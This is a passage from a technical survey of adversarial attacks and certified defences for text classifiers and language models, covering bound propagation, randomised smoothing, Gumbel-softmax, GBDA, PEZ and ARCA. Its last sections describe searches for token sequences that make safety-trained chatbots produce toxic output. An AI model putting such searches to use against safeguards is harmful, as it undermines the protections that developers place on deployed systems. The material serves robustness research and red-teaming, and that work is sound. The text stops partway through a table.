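| Convolutional, with random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional, IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |

For the convolutional network with IBP training, robust accuracy must be between 74.2% and 75.0%. At most 0.8% of the reviews are robust but lack a certificate, so a loose bound rarely changes the verdict, though the bound on J may still be far too high on many reviews. For the network trained on random substitutions, the range is 34.9 points wide. Either the attack is weak or the bound is loose, and the range alone doesn't show which.

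The bracket is narrow after IBP training because training directly reduces the bound. Jia and colleagues minimised

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst loss

where κ sets the balance. They began with boxes shrunk to the original words and gradually expanded them to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start cut the certified accuracy of a simpler model, which averages word embeddings, from 68.8% to 46.6% on development data. The convolutional network lost about five points.

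They also trained a layer that transforms each embedding before IBP computes the box, so that a word and its substitutes can fit in a smaller box. Without this layer, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy.

IBP training reduced the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The IBP-trained network reached only 86% on its training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help. But once the network was trained, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack.

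A simpler defence would be to give neighbouring words the same embedding, so that swapping them could not affect the model. Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours linked 19,122 words of their 50,000-word vocabulary into one group, which included both "good" and "bad".

Flawed substitution sets are a problem for certificates too. If a swap such as "worst" to "toughest", one of the paper's examples, changes the correct label, the certificate guarantees that the model will misclassify the changed sentence.

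### Limiting the number of substitutions

Boxes around each word cannot express a limit such as "at most three typos", because they let every position change at once. Huang and colleagues found a region that accounts for the limit.

Let x₀ be the embeddings of the original text, joined into one long vector, and let d₁ to d_M be the changes produced by each of the M possible single substitutions. For one substitution, the region is the convex hull of x₀ and all the points x₀ + dₘ. For up to δ substitutions, Huang and colleagues stretch the region away from x₀ and use the points x₀ + δdₘ. A text with δ substitutions at different positions is then the average of δ of these points:

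x₀ + d₁ + … + d_δ = (1/δ) Σ (x₀ + δdᵢ)

It therefore lies in the hull, and so do texts with fewer substitutions. The hull has at most M + 1 corners, whatever δ is. But the stretching makes the region looser. With δ = 3, each corner other than x₀ moves one character's embedding three times as far as a real typo would, to a point that generally isn't the embedding of any character.

Huang and colleagues call this region a simplex. They run each corner through the network's first layer and record the lowest and highest value of each output. A linear function over a hull reaches its lowest and highest values at corners, so these bounds are exact for the region. For the earlier triangle, this method gives a ReLU output of 0, while the box allowed values up to 1. Later layers use ordinary IBP.

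The researchers kept some of their tests small enough to check every allowed text. In one test, a classifier read film-review sentences character by character, and the adversary could make up to three typos by replacing characters with their neighbours on the keyboard. The largest sentence had 1,436,026 allowed versions.

| Training | Unaltered text | Against HotFlip | On every version |
|---|---|---|---|
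| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| HotFlip attacks | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

After training on HotFlip attacks, the model seemed almost completely robust to HotFlip. But on 49.1% of the test sentences, exhaustive search found an error that HotFlip had missed. After IBP training, the model's accuracy was the same under HotFlip and exhaustive search.

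HotFlip did much better when the set was smaller. In a test with synonyms instead of typos, no sentence had more than 5,136 versions. The HotFlip-trained model scored 76.8% against HotFlip and 74.6% when every version was checked, close to the IBP-trained model's 77.2% and 76.5%.

IBP certified few texts for models trained in other ways. Huang and colleagues suspected that synonyms lay too far apart in embedding space, which made the region large. When they switched to counter-fitted embeddings, which put synonyms closer together, the share of texts IBP could certify rose by up to 33.2%. Huang and colleagues used only shallow networks and expected the bounds to loosen with depth.

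### Bounds for transformers

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bound propagation (IBP) on BERT and got no usable result, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, replaced the intervals with linear bounds. For each number h inside the network, they keep two linear functions of the input x that enclose it:

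Λ_L · x + Δ_L ≤ h ≤ Λ_U · x + Δ_U

Linear bounds preserve relationships that IBP discards. In the three-token example, IBP bounds z + (4 − z) between 0 and 8, while linear bounds cancel the two z terms and give exactly 4.

Nonlinear steps still need an approximation. For a ReLU whose input lies between a negative l and a positive u, a common choice is

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Attention layers also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. For x between l_x and u_x and y between l_y and u_y, the product (x − l_x)(u_y − y) cannot be negative. Expanding it gives the upper bound that Shi and colleagues use:

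xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

They trained transformers with one to three layers from scratch and let the adversary move one word's embedding within a ball. They then computed the largest radius they could certify. For comparison, they tried replacing the word with every other word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The certified radius cannot exceed this distance. The table gives the average certified radius as a percentage of the average of this distance, using Euclidean distance.

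| Layers | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 69% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 7% | 29% |

These averages cover only ten test examples per model. The table also doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from loose linear bounds and how much from points that belong to no word but change the label at a shorter distance than any real word does. IBP did far worse. Its average radius on Yelp fell from 0.00031 with one layer to 0.0000000007 with three. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too challenging to verify tightly.

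*DeepT*, the method in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021), uses zonotopes. A zonotope writes each number as a centre plus multiples of noise terms that different numbers can share. In the three-token example, with ε between −1 and 1,

z = 2 + 2ε and 4 − z = 2 − 2ε

so their product is 4 − 4ε². Since ε² cannot be negative, J is at most 4, the exact hull maximum. For transformers, DeepT certified average radii 28 times as large as the previous best method. It also certified long texts in which any word could change to any of its synonyms, where trying every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Part of the improvement comes from using the fact that the weights in a softmax sum to 1, according to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022).

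Work on linear bounds has continued. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that a product has another upper bound of the same form:

xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y

Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid, so they use gradients to choose the weights. In the three-token example, with x = z and y = 4 − z, Shi and colleagues' bound is 4z and the other is 16 − 4z. Each has a maximum of 16 on the interval. Their equal-weight average is 8 everywhere, which is half of that but still twice the hull maximum.

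Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested ten models on 140 tasks each. Their certified radius was up to 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues with six layers, and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. It improved little with one layer. They did not compare their method with DeepT, so these results don't show which is tighter.

Their tests also perturbed only one word at a time. If only real words matter, this case doesn't need a certificate, because running the model with every word in the vocabulary gives an exact answer. Certificates become necessary when many words can change together, but the bounds are generally looser then. In Shi and colleagues' three-layer Yelp model, perturbing two words instead of one reduced the average certified radius from 0.072 to 0.035.

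### Searching inside the hull

Adversarial training needs a quick way to find difficult inputs, but it doesn't need a certificate for every text. Some methods therefore search the hull for a point where the model's loss is high, without trying to bound the loss over the whole hull.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) introduced a method known as DNE. It replaces each word's embedding with a random blend of the embeddings in its substitution set:

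ν = Σ βⱼeⱼ

The weights β come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to 1. A concentration parameter c controls how evenly the weights are spread. For K words with the same c, the expected sum of squared weights is

(c + 1)/(Kc + 1)

This sum is 1 for a single word and 1/K for an equal blend of K words. With five words, it averages 0.33 when c = 1 and 0.73 when c = 0.1, so a lower c gives points closer to real words. DNE then follows the gradient from the sampled points to find points within the hull that have higher loss.

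DNE also widens each hull to include the neighbours of a word's neighbours. If an attacker has already replaced a word, the classifier builds its hull around the substitute instead. That hull may barely overlap with the original word's hull, and widening both during training increases the overlap. But it also brings in words that may not be synonyms of the original.

*Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination*, or ASCC, is the method in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. It optimises the blend's weights directly and adds a penalty based on entropy to keep the blend close to real words, as *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) explains. In its simplest form, an objective with such a penalty is

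J(Σ w_v e_v) − λH(w), where H(w) = −Σ w_v log w_v

The entropy H is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when every word has the same weight.

In the three-token example, the blend with the lowest entropy at z = 2 is two thirds B and one third C, with H = 0.64. With λ = 2, this blend scores 4 − 1.27 = 2.73, while B alone scores 3. B is then the best point in the hull, so rounding leaves it unchanged. With λ = 1, the blend scores 3.36 and still beats B.

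However, the penalty makes the search harder. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as weight first leaves a single word, so every word becomes a local maximum, including A and C, where J is zero. A search that gets close enough to a poor word will stay there. With λ = 2, this happens only very close to A or C, but a larger λ makes it happen from farther away.

Neither DNE nor ASCC gives a certificate, because gradient ascent may miss the worst point in the hull. The result is also not a lower bound on J\* unless the search ends at a corner.

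### Certificates from random changes

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote, without using the hull or layer-by-layer bounds. If the vote is lopsided enough, a limited change to the original text cannot reverse it. The method uses only the model's predictions, so the bound does not loosen as the model gets deeper. But the certificate covers only the vote, so the model may still fail when used alone.

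SAFER, from 2020, makes the random copies by swapping words for synonyms. The paper on causal intervention reports that SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. It attributes the drop to the random swaps connecting many unrelated words, much like the chains that put "good" and "bad" in one group. The paper's own method, CISS, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

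*CluCERT* (2025) extends smoothing against word substitutions to large language models, with tests that include math problems and text classification. It generates 1,000 altered copies of each input.

Smoothing can also handle insertions and deletions, which are difficult for a hull because inserting one token shifts every later token. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) notes that transformer verifiers that use norm balls around embeddings cover only substitutions. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni had already certified LSTMs against combinations of changes such as swapping synonyms and duplicating words, in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021).

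*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) defines robustness within an edit-distance limit as the correct label having the highest score on every text within k character edits of the original. *RS-Del* (2023) certifies this kind of robustness by random deletion, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applies the same idea to text classification.

RS-Del deletes each symbol independently with probability p and then classifies what is left. Let μ be the share of the vote that goes to the correct label. Suppose an adversary substitutes r symbols. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r of them, and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. In the worst case, the attack succeeds whenever any of its symbols survives. The correct label's share after the attack is therefore at least

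μ − 1 + pʳ

RS-Del proves the same bound for any mix of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. With two labels, the classifier is safe if this bound is above one half. μ is estimated from a finite sample of votes, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

The bound requires deleting most of the symbols, because pʳ must be above one half even if every vote is correct. Deleting half the symbols cannot certify a single edit, and deleting 90% certifies at most six. To cover an attacker who adds 20 tokens to a prompt, the classifier would have to delete about 97% of the tokens and still classify the remainder correctly.

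## Searching over token distributions, 2021 to early 2023

An attacker who searches a convex hull may end at a blend that rounds to useless tokens. Another relaxation keeps the blend's weights but treats them as probabilities. If two tokens have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the attacker draws one of them at random with those probabilities instead of mixing them.

The attacker then adjusts the probabilities so that the drawn texts have a high J on average. Probabilities can change by small amounts, so gradients are useful again. Every text the attacker draws consists of real tokens.

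### Expected J and J at the average embedding

Let πᵢ(v) be the probability of token v at position i, and suppose the attacker draws each position independently. The expected value of J is

F(π) = Σ π₁(x₁) · … · πₙ(xₙ) · J(x₁, …, xₙ)

where the sum runs over all token sequences. It is easy to confuse F with the value of J at the average embeddings:

J(ē₁, …, ēₙ), where ēᵢ = Σ πᵢ(v) e_v

The attacker computes F by running the model on every sequence and averaging the results, and computes the other quantity by averaging the embeddings and running the model once.

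In the three-token example, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. J is 3 at B and 0 at A and C, so F = 3b. The average embedding is z = b + 4c. If A and C each have probability one half, then z = 2 and J(z) = 4, the highest value in the hull. But the attacker would only draw A or C, so F = 0. F reaches its maximum of 3 when b = 1, which puts all the probability on B, a real token.

### Why the relaxation gap is zero

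The same thing happens with any number of positions. Keep the probabilities fixed everywhere except at position i, and group the sequences by their token at that position:

F(π) = Σ_v πᵢ(v) · F(π | xᵢ = v)

F(π | xᵢ = v) is the expected J when position i holds v and the attacker draws the other positions as before. These values do not depend on πᵢ, so F is linear in πᵢ.

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so moving all the probability at position i to the token with the highest F(π | xᵢ = v) never lowers F. Repeating this at every position leaves a single sequence whose J is at least the original F. The maximum of F is therefore J\*, and the relaxation gap is zero. *A Faster Method for Tracking and Scoring Videos Corresponding to Sentences* (2014) gives a similar theorem for labelling problems, showing that allowing fractional choices does not change the best value.

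F is an average over real texts, so it never exceeds J\*. *Variational Optimization* (Staines and Barber, 2012) uses this bound to optimise discrete functions with gradients. If F = 2, some real sequence has a J of at least 2, whereas a value of 2 at a blended embedding doesn't guarantee that such a sequence exists. If several sequences tie for the best J, the optimal distribution may spread over them, but every sequence it can produce is optimal. *Exact MAP inference in general higher-order graphical models using linear programming* (2017) proves this for a more general problem.

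The proof also gives a way to round without worsening the objective. But with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each conditional value at the first position is an average over 32,000^19 sequences, so the attacker can only estimate it from samples.

### Why the search stays hard

Because the gap is zero, an efficient method for maximising F would also solve the original problem, so NP-hardness carries over. In the earlier max-cut example, let pᵢ be the probability that position i holds the token with embedding 1. Then

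F = Σ [ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) + pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) ]

with one term for each line. A computer can evaluate this sum and its gradient almost instantly, yet maximising it is still NP-hard.

F is linear in each position's probabilities but not in all of them together, which sometimes lets gradient ascent find improvements that single-token swaps miss. For example, when J = z₁z₂ and both tokens start at 0, changing either token alone doesn't increase J. If each position instead starts with an even chance of holding 0 or 1, then F = p₁p₂ has a slope of one half in both directions, and gradient ascent reaches the best pair, where both tokens are 1.

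But suppose the pair (0, 0) also scores 0.5, while the mixed pairs still score 0. Then

F = p₁p₂ + 0.5(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and the slope in p₁ is 1.5p₂ − 0.5. If both probabilities start at 0.1, both slopes are negative, and the search ends at (0, 0) with half the best score. More generally, when all the probability is on one text, the slope of F towards another token is exactly the gain from that swap. If every single swap lowers J, the text is a local maximum of F. Liu and colleagues' local search gets stuck at the same texts.

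The attacker also has to estimate the gradient of F. Let each πᵢ be the softmax of a list of adjustable scores θᵢ. The score-function estimator uses the identity

∇F = average of J(x) · ∇ log P(x)

where P(x) is the probability of drawing x. It needs only the value of J on real texts, and it is correct on average. But it is very noisy. With equal probabilities in the three-token example, the true slope for B's score is 2/3. One draw in three gives an estimate of 2, and the other two give 0. In the 20-position search, each run of the model returns a single number to guide 640,000 scores.

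### Drawing tokens with Gumbel noise

A less noisy estimator would use the model's own gradient, which requires a smooth path from the scores to the model's input. Two groups independently found the same path. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, called it Gumbel-Softmax, which became the usual name, while Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, called it the concrete distribution.

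Both start from an older method for sampling a token with probabilities π. The method draws a number u_v uniformly between 0 and 1 for each token v, computes the Gumbel noise g_v = −log(−log u_v), and chooses the token with the highest log π_v + g_v.

To see why this gives the right probabilities, rewrite the score as

log π_v + g_v = −log( −log u_v / π_v )

The quantity −log u_v is an exponential waiting time with rate 1, and dividing it by π_v changes the rate to π_v. The token with the shortest wait has the highest score. The probability density for v finishing first, at time t, is π_v e^(−t), because the rates sum to 1. Integrating over all t gives π_v, the probability that v has the highest score.

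This puts all the randomness into the noise, so the chosen token is a fixed function of the scores. But it is a step function. Small changes in the scores usually leave the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice with a softmax:

y_v = exp((log π_v + g_v)/τ) / Σ_w exp((log π_w + g_w)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights spread. As τ approaches 0, y becomes a one-hot vector, and as τ grows, the weights become equal. At any temperature, the token with the largest weight is a correct draw from π.

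Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the uniform draws are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. The noisy scores are −0.61, −0.17 and −0.94, so B has the highest score. The table shows the same draw at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Embedding z | J(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.332 | 0.347 | 0.321 | 1.63 | 3.86 |
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.473 | 0.220 | 1.35 | 3.58 |
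| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.986 | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.98 |

At temperatures 1 and 10, J is higher than any real token can achieve. The relaxation gap returns because the model again receives blends of tokens instead of single tokens.

### The temperature trade-off

At a high temperature, the weights are nearly equal for any probabilities. In the example, J approaches 3.89 for every π, so its gradient is little help in identifying the best token. The search follows the gradient of J on blends, a biased estimate of the gradient of F.

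At a low temperature, the bias shrinks but the noise grows. Take two tokens and let s be the difference between their noisy scores. One token's weight is y = 1/(1 + e^(−s/τ)), and the slope of y with respect to s is

y(1 − y)/τ

The slope peaks at 1/(4τ) when the scores tie and is close to zero unless they nearly tie. Cutting τ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the peak from 2.5 to 25 but makes near-ties about ten times rarer, so the average slope hardly changes but its variance grows about tenfold.

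The low-temperature gradient is right on average because the near-ties give the slope of J at points all along the line between the two embeddings, and the average slope over that line is the true gain from the swap. HotFlip estimates the gain using only the slope at the current token's embedding.

Experiments outside text show the same trade-off. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) compared Gumbel-softmax gradients with exact ones over simulations of increasing length. At a temperature of 0.1, the average estimate stayed close to the exact gradient. At 1.0, the estimates varied little but moved further from the exact gradient as the simulation went on.

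Jang and colleagues recommend starting at a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero. In one experiment, they stopped at 0.5. *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023) reports that this was difficult in practice. Its experiments needed a minimum temperature to keep the gradients from diverging, and even then the researchers had to clip occasional huge gradients that would otherwise have ruined training.

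Jang and colleagues tested variables with at most ten options, whereas a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

### GBDA: a distribution of adversarial texts

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) applied Gumbel-softmax to attacks on text classifiers. Its method, GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), keeps a table Θ with one score for every token at every position. All scores start at zero except those of the original text's tokens, which start at 12 or 15. With GPT-2's vocabulary, those starting scores give each original token a probability of about 76% or 98%.

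GBDA minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = margin loss + λ₁ × fluency penalty + λ₂ × similarity penalty

The margin loss is the correct label's score minus the highest wrong label's score, plus a constant κ. Guo and colleagues set it to zero once the wrong label leads by κ, so making the classifier more confident in its mistake does not lower the loss further.

The fluency penalty comes from a language model with the same tokenizer as the classifier:

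−Σᵢ Σ_v yᵢ(v) log p(v | earlier blends)

where yᵢ is the Gumbel-softmax draw at position i. For one-hot draws, this is the total negative log-probability of a real text, the quantity that perplexity averages. Without this penalty, GBDA's texts contained more nonsense.

The similarity penalty is 1 minus BERTScore. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token into a vector that depends on its context. It then matches each original token to the token in the new text with the most similar vector and averages these similarities, giving more weight to rare tokens. Both penalties have gradients, so GBDA needs no synonym list and can change every position at once. But a large enough drop in the margin loss can outweigh the penalties.

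Guo and colleagues ran 100 updates per text, with ten Gumbel-softmax samples in each. They then sampled up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and stopped at the first one that the classifier mislabelled. They note that some samples may fail even after a successful optimisation, because the optimised loss is only an approximation.

The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. For the transfer column, Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities against GPT-2 and then tried up to 1,000 texts on BERT.

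| Dataset | No attack | GBDA on BERT | GBDA transferred from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 10.6 |
| Yelp | 97.3 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| IMDB | 93.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 11.4 |

The transfer attack used only BERT's output labels and needed an average of 43 to 116 queries to BERT, compared with 213 to 454 for BERT-Attack. These counts exclude the work of optimising against GPT-2. GBDA took about 20 seconds per text when attacking a model directly, roughly the same as BERT-Attack.

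These results don't show that the relaxation is tight. Even if only 5% of the drawn texts fool the classifier, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 independent draws will. On Yelp, the transfer attack did better than the direct one, presumably because it could draw ten times as many texts. In 2023, a brute-force test checked GBDA against language-model attacks already known to exist.

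The evidence that GBDA preserves meaning is also weak. Guo and colleagues measured similarity in meaning with a sentence encoder, and Chiang and Lee found that such encoders barely separate antonyms from synonyms. In one of GBDA's examples, the classifier had to judge whether a statement about pesticide limits followed from another sentence. GBDA changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", which removes the negation, so the correct label may have changed.

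The gap is no longer zero when GBDA replaces real tokens with blends. GBDA also lacks the explicit control over the entropy of its probabilities that later methods added. It can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them. It needs a lot of memory, since a 239-word review has at least 12 million scores with GPT-2's vocabulary.

Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *SPARTA* (2025) adapted it to attack models that outline objects in an image from a written description, and *Claudini* (2026) lists it among the earlier attacks that AI agents tried to improve on.

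### Straight-through gradients

A straight-through estimator runs the model on real tokens but computes the gradient as if the input had been a blend. Let y be a Gumbel-softmax draw and h the one-hot vector for its largest entry. The input is

y + stopgrad(h − y)

where stopgrad tells the software to treat what is inside it as a constant when computing gradients. The value of the input is exactly h, but its derivative is that of y. Every J that the search computes therefore belongs to a real text, and the average is an unbiased estimate of F.

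The straight-through estimator is older than Gumbel-softmax. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who treated a hard threshold as if it passed its input through unchanged when computing gradients. The paper calls the resulting gradient estimate clearly biased and says its sign is reliable for only a single layer. *MuProp* (2015) found that the estimator works well in practice, but that an unbiased alternative did significantly better on some tasks.

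Lowering the temperature does not always remove the bias. With two tokens and a temperature near zero, the ordinary Gumbel-softmax gradient averages the slope of J over the whole line between them, while the straight-through version averages only the slopes at the two ends.

In the three-token example, this makes no difference because the slopes at A and C, 4 and −4, average to 0, the correct gain. But with two tokens at 0 and 1 and J(z) = 3z² − 2z³, J rises from 0 to 1 while its slope is zero at both ends, so the straight-through gradient is zero despite the improvement. A classifier that is very confident on both texts could produce a similar curve. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) proves more generally that the remaining bias depends on the distance between the real embedding and the blend.

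Straight-through gradients are also noisy at low temperatures. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over all the Gumbel samples that would have produced the same token. This leaves the bias unchanged at a given temperature but makes lower temperatures usable.

### PEZ: a continuous copy of the prompt

PEZ, the method of Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, uses the straight-through idea without probabilities or noise. Its developers wanted prompts of real tokens that would improve a model's performance at a task. PEZ keeps a continuous vector for each position and repeats three steps:

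1. Find the real token whose embedding is nearest to each continuous vector.
2. Run the model on those tokens and compute the gradient at their embeddings.
3. Apply that gradient to the continuous vectors, without rounding them.

At the end, it returns the nearest tokens.

Suppose the search in the three-token example starts at A with a step size of 0.1. The slope at A is 4, so the continuous copy moves to 0.4. Rounding now would undo the step, but PEZ keeps the 0.4, and the next step takes the copy to 0.8, where the nearest token is B. Small gradients can thus add up until they cause a swap. Wen and colleagues took the idea of keeping a continuous copy from training neural networks with binary weights, where it works better than rounding at each step.

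The example also shows that the search can fail to settle on B, the best token. The slope at B is 2, so the copy keeps moving in steps of 0.2. When it passes 2.5, the nearest token becomes C, whose slope of −4 moves the copy back towards B. The sequence B, B, C then keeps repeating, so the final token depends on when the search stops. Keeping the best prompt found so far solves this, as *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) did when it ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image.

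PEZ computes the gradient at one point and applies it at another, so a small enough step is no longer guaranteed to improve the objective. It also returns a single prompt, whereas GBDA can sample many texts.

Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find ten-token prompts that help GPT-2 Large classify text. They compared it with two methods that round after every step and with a soft prompt, whose embeddings can take any values. The table shows accuracy in percent. PEZ optimised only for the task, not for fluency.

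| Method | SST-2 | AG News | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, then rounding | 87.56 | 74.36 | 87.75 |
| FluentPrompt (adds noise and a fluency penalty) | 88.33 | 74.62 | 87.42 |
| PEZ | 88.12 | 77.06 | 87.70 |
| Soft prompt | 93.35 | 92.76 | 94.65 |

PEZ did better than the other token methods on AG News and about the same on the two sentiment tasks. Wen and colleagues label the first row AutoPrompt, but their version omits the rescoring of candidates, which they considered to require too much computation. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether PEZ beats a full shortlist search.

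On AG News, the soft prompt scored 15.7 points higher than PEZ. The difference may reflect both a relaxation gap and PEZ's failure to find better token prompts.

Soft prompts did worse when the model changed. Wen and colleagues also searched for eight-token prompts that match a picture according to CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image. They gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion, an image generator with the same text encoder, and measured how closely the new pictures resembled the originals. On one dataset, PEZ's prompts scored 0.697 and the soft prompts 0.408. Longer token prompts kept improving the CLIP objective, but the generated pictures matched the originals best at around 16 tokens.

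## Coordinate search on large language models, 2023

In early 2023, searches that had worked well on text classifiers mostly failed on chatbots, and nobody knew whether the chatbots were robust or the searches were too weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried two of these searches on three models. GBDA optimises token probabilities, and ARCA, from March 2023, changes one token at a time. Each search could choose up to 30 tokens to try to make the model produce a given toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

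The table shows how often each search succeeded, depending on whether its tokens came before or after the user's question. Only Vicuna had training against toxic output.

| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The chat format made the task harder because chat software inserts fixed markers between the user's message and the model's reply, so the adversary cannot choose the tokens immediately before the output. Distance from the output clearly mattered on LLaMA, where ARCA's success fell from 61% to 2% when the question also separated the adversary's tokens from the output. On Vicuna, both searches did badly with or without the question in between.

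### A test with known solutions

An attack on Vicuna can fail because no sequence of 30 tokens produces the phrase, or because many do and the search missed them. The success rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it depends on both J\* and how close the search comes to it. Carlini and colleagues therefore built problems they knew had a solution, so that any failure had to come from the search.

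Choosing a target first and then looking for a prompt that produces it could take forever. They worked in the other direction:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Put many different token sequences of a fixed length in front of it, and record what GPT-2 generates next each time.
3. Keep the passage if the model nearly always gives the same continuation but occasionally gives another.
4. Make the rarest continuation the target.

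In one example, the passage is the single word "Barack", which GPT-2 nearly always follows with "Obama". But if the preceding text has just opened a square bracket, the model may close the bracket instead. An adversary who has to make the model produce the closing bracket therefore has at least one solution.

When there were too many sequences to try them all, the researchers sampled a million at random. Even two tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary form 2.5 billion sequences, so their "brute force" was presumably random sampling in most cases. They set the target's probability at one in a million and gave the adversary 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They also ran the searches with more tokens than the known solution needed. The table shows averages over eight sets of problems.

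| Tokens allowed | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed a solution in nearly nine out of ten problems, and in more than two-thirds even with ten times as many tokens. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

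It was not evidence that Vicuna was vulnerable either. Carlini and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is easier to attack, so a search that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a safety-trained model. But their problems were deliberately hard, with very rare targets, and ARCA produced toxic phrases on GPT-2 up to 84% of the time. We therefore can't use the 11.1% to estimate how often ARCA would miss a solution on Vicuna.

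Carlini and colleagues got their evidence of vulnerability by attacking the image inputs of four models that accept both images and text. They used projected gradient descent and succeeded every time within 500 steps. These models turn an image into vectors and process them alongside the token embeddings, so the attacks showed that some continuous inputs produce harmful output. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find text that did the same. The image attacks could not prove this, because a high J at a continuous input doesn't guarantee that any token sequence scores as high. GCG, which Carlini and Nasr helped develop, confirmed the conjecture later that year.

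### ARCA and the averaged gradient

ARCA comes from Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. They wanted to find a prompt x and an output o that together show some surprising behaviour, such as a French prompt with an English continuation. If φ(x, o) scores the behaviour, the search maximises

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where λ sets the balance. The second term stands in for the requirement that the model really outputs o when it always picks its most probable next token. That requirement has no useful gradient, while the log-probability does. If p(o | x) is above one half, the requirement holds automatically, because each token of o must then have a probability above one half given the tokens before it.

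The search is a coordinate ascent, which means that it improves one position while holding all the others fixed and then moves on to the next. At position i, it works as follows:

1. Put k random tokens at position i, one at a time, and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding there. Call these gradients g₁ to g_k.
2. Score every token v in the vocabulary by e_v · (g₁ + … + g_k)/k.
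3. Run the model on the tokens with the highest scores and keep the best one.

AutoPrompt also scores the vocabulary and then checks a shortlist, but it uses a single gradient, taken at the current token. Jones and colleagues suggest that a gradient averaged over random tokens is less noisy and describes the objective better across the whole vocabulary.

In the three-token example, the slopes at A, B and C are 4, 2 and −4, with an average of 2/3. For a search that starts at A, using the average instead of the slope at A lowers the estimated gain from moving to C from 16 to 2.67. The true gain is 0, so the error is much smaller, but C still ranks above B, whose estimate is 0.67. No linear score could put B first, because B's embedding lies between the other two. The search still has to run the model on both candidates to find that B is better.

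Jones and colleagues also had to correct the gradient for output positions. An output token's embedding affects only the probabilities of later tokens, so its gradient does not reflect how likely the model was to generate that token, and at the last output position the gradient is zero. One forward pass gives this missing probability exactly for every token in the vocabulary, so ARCA adds it to the estimate. ARCA sometimes found French or German prompts with English continuations, while AutoPrompt never did.

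With a fixed output, the repair has no effect on the ranking, so the remaining difference between ARCA and AutoPrompt is the averaging. In one such test, the researchers looked for prompts that make a model produce the name of a US senator:

| Model and allowed tokens | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any | 72% | 58% |
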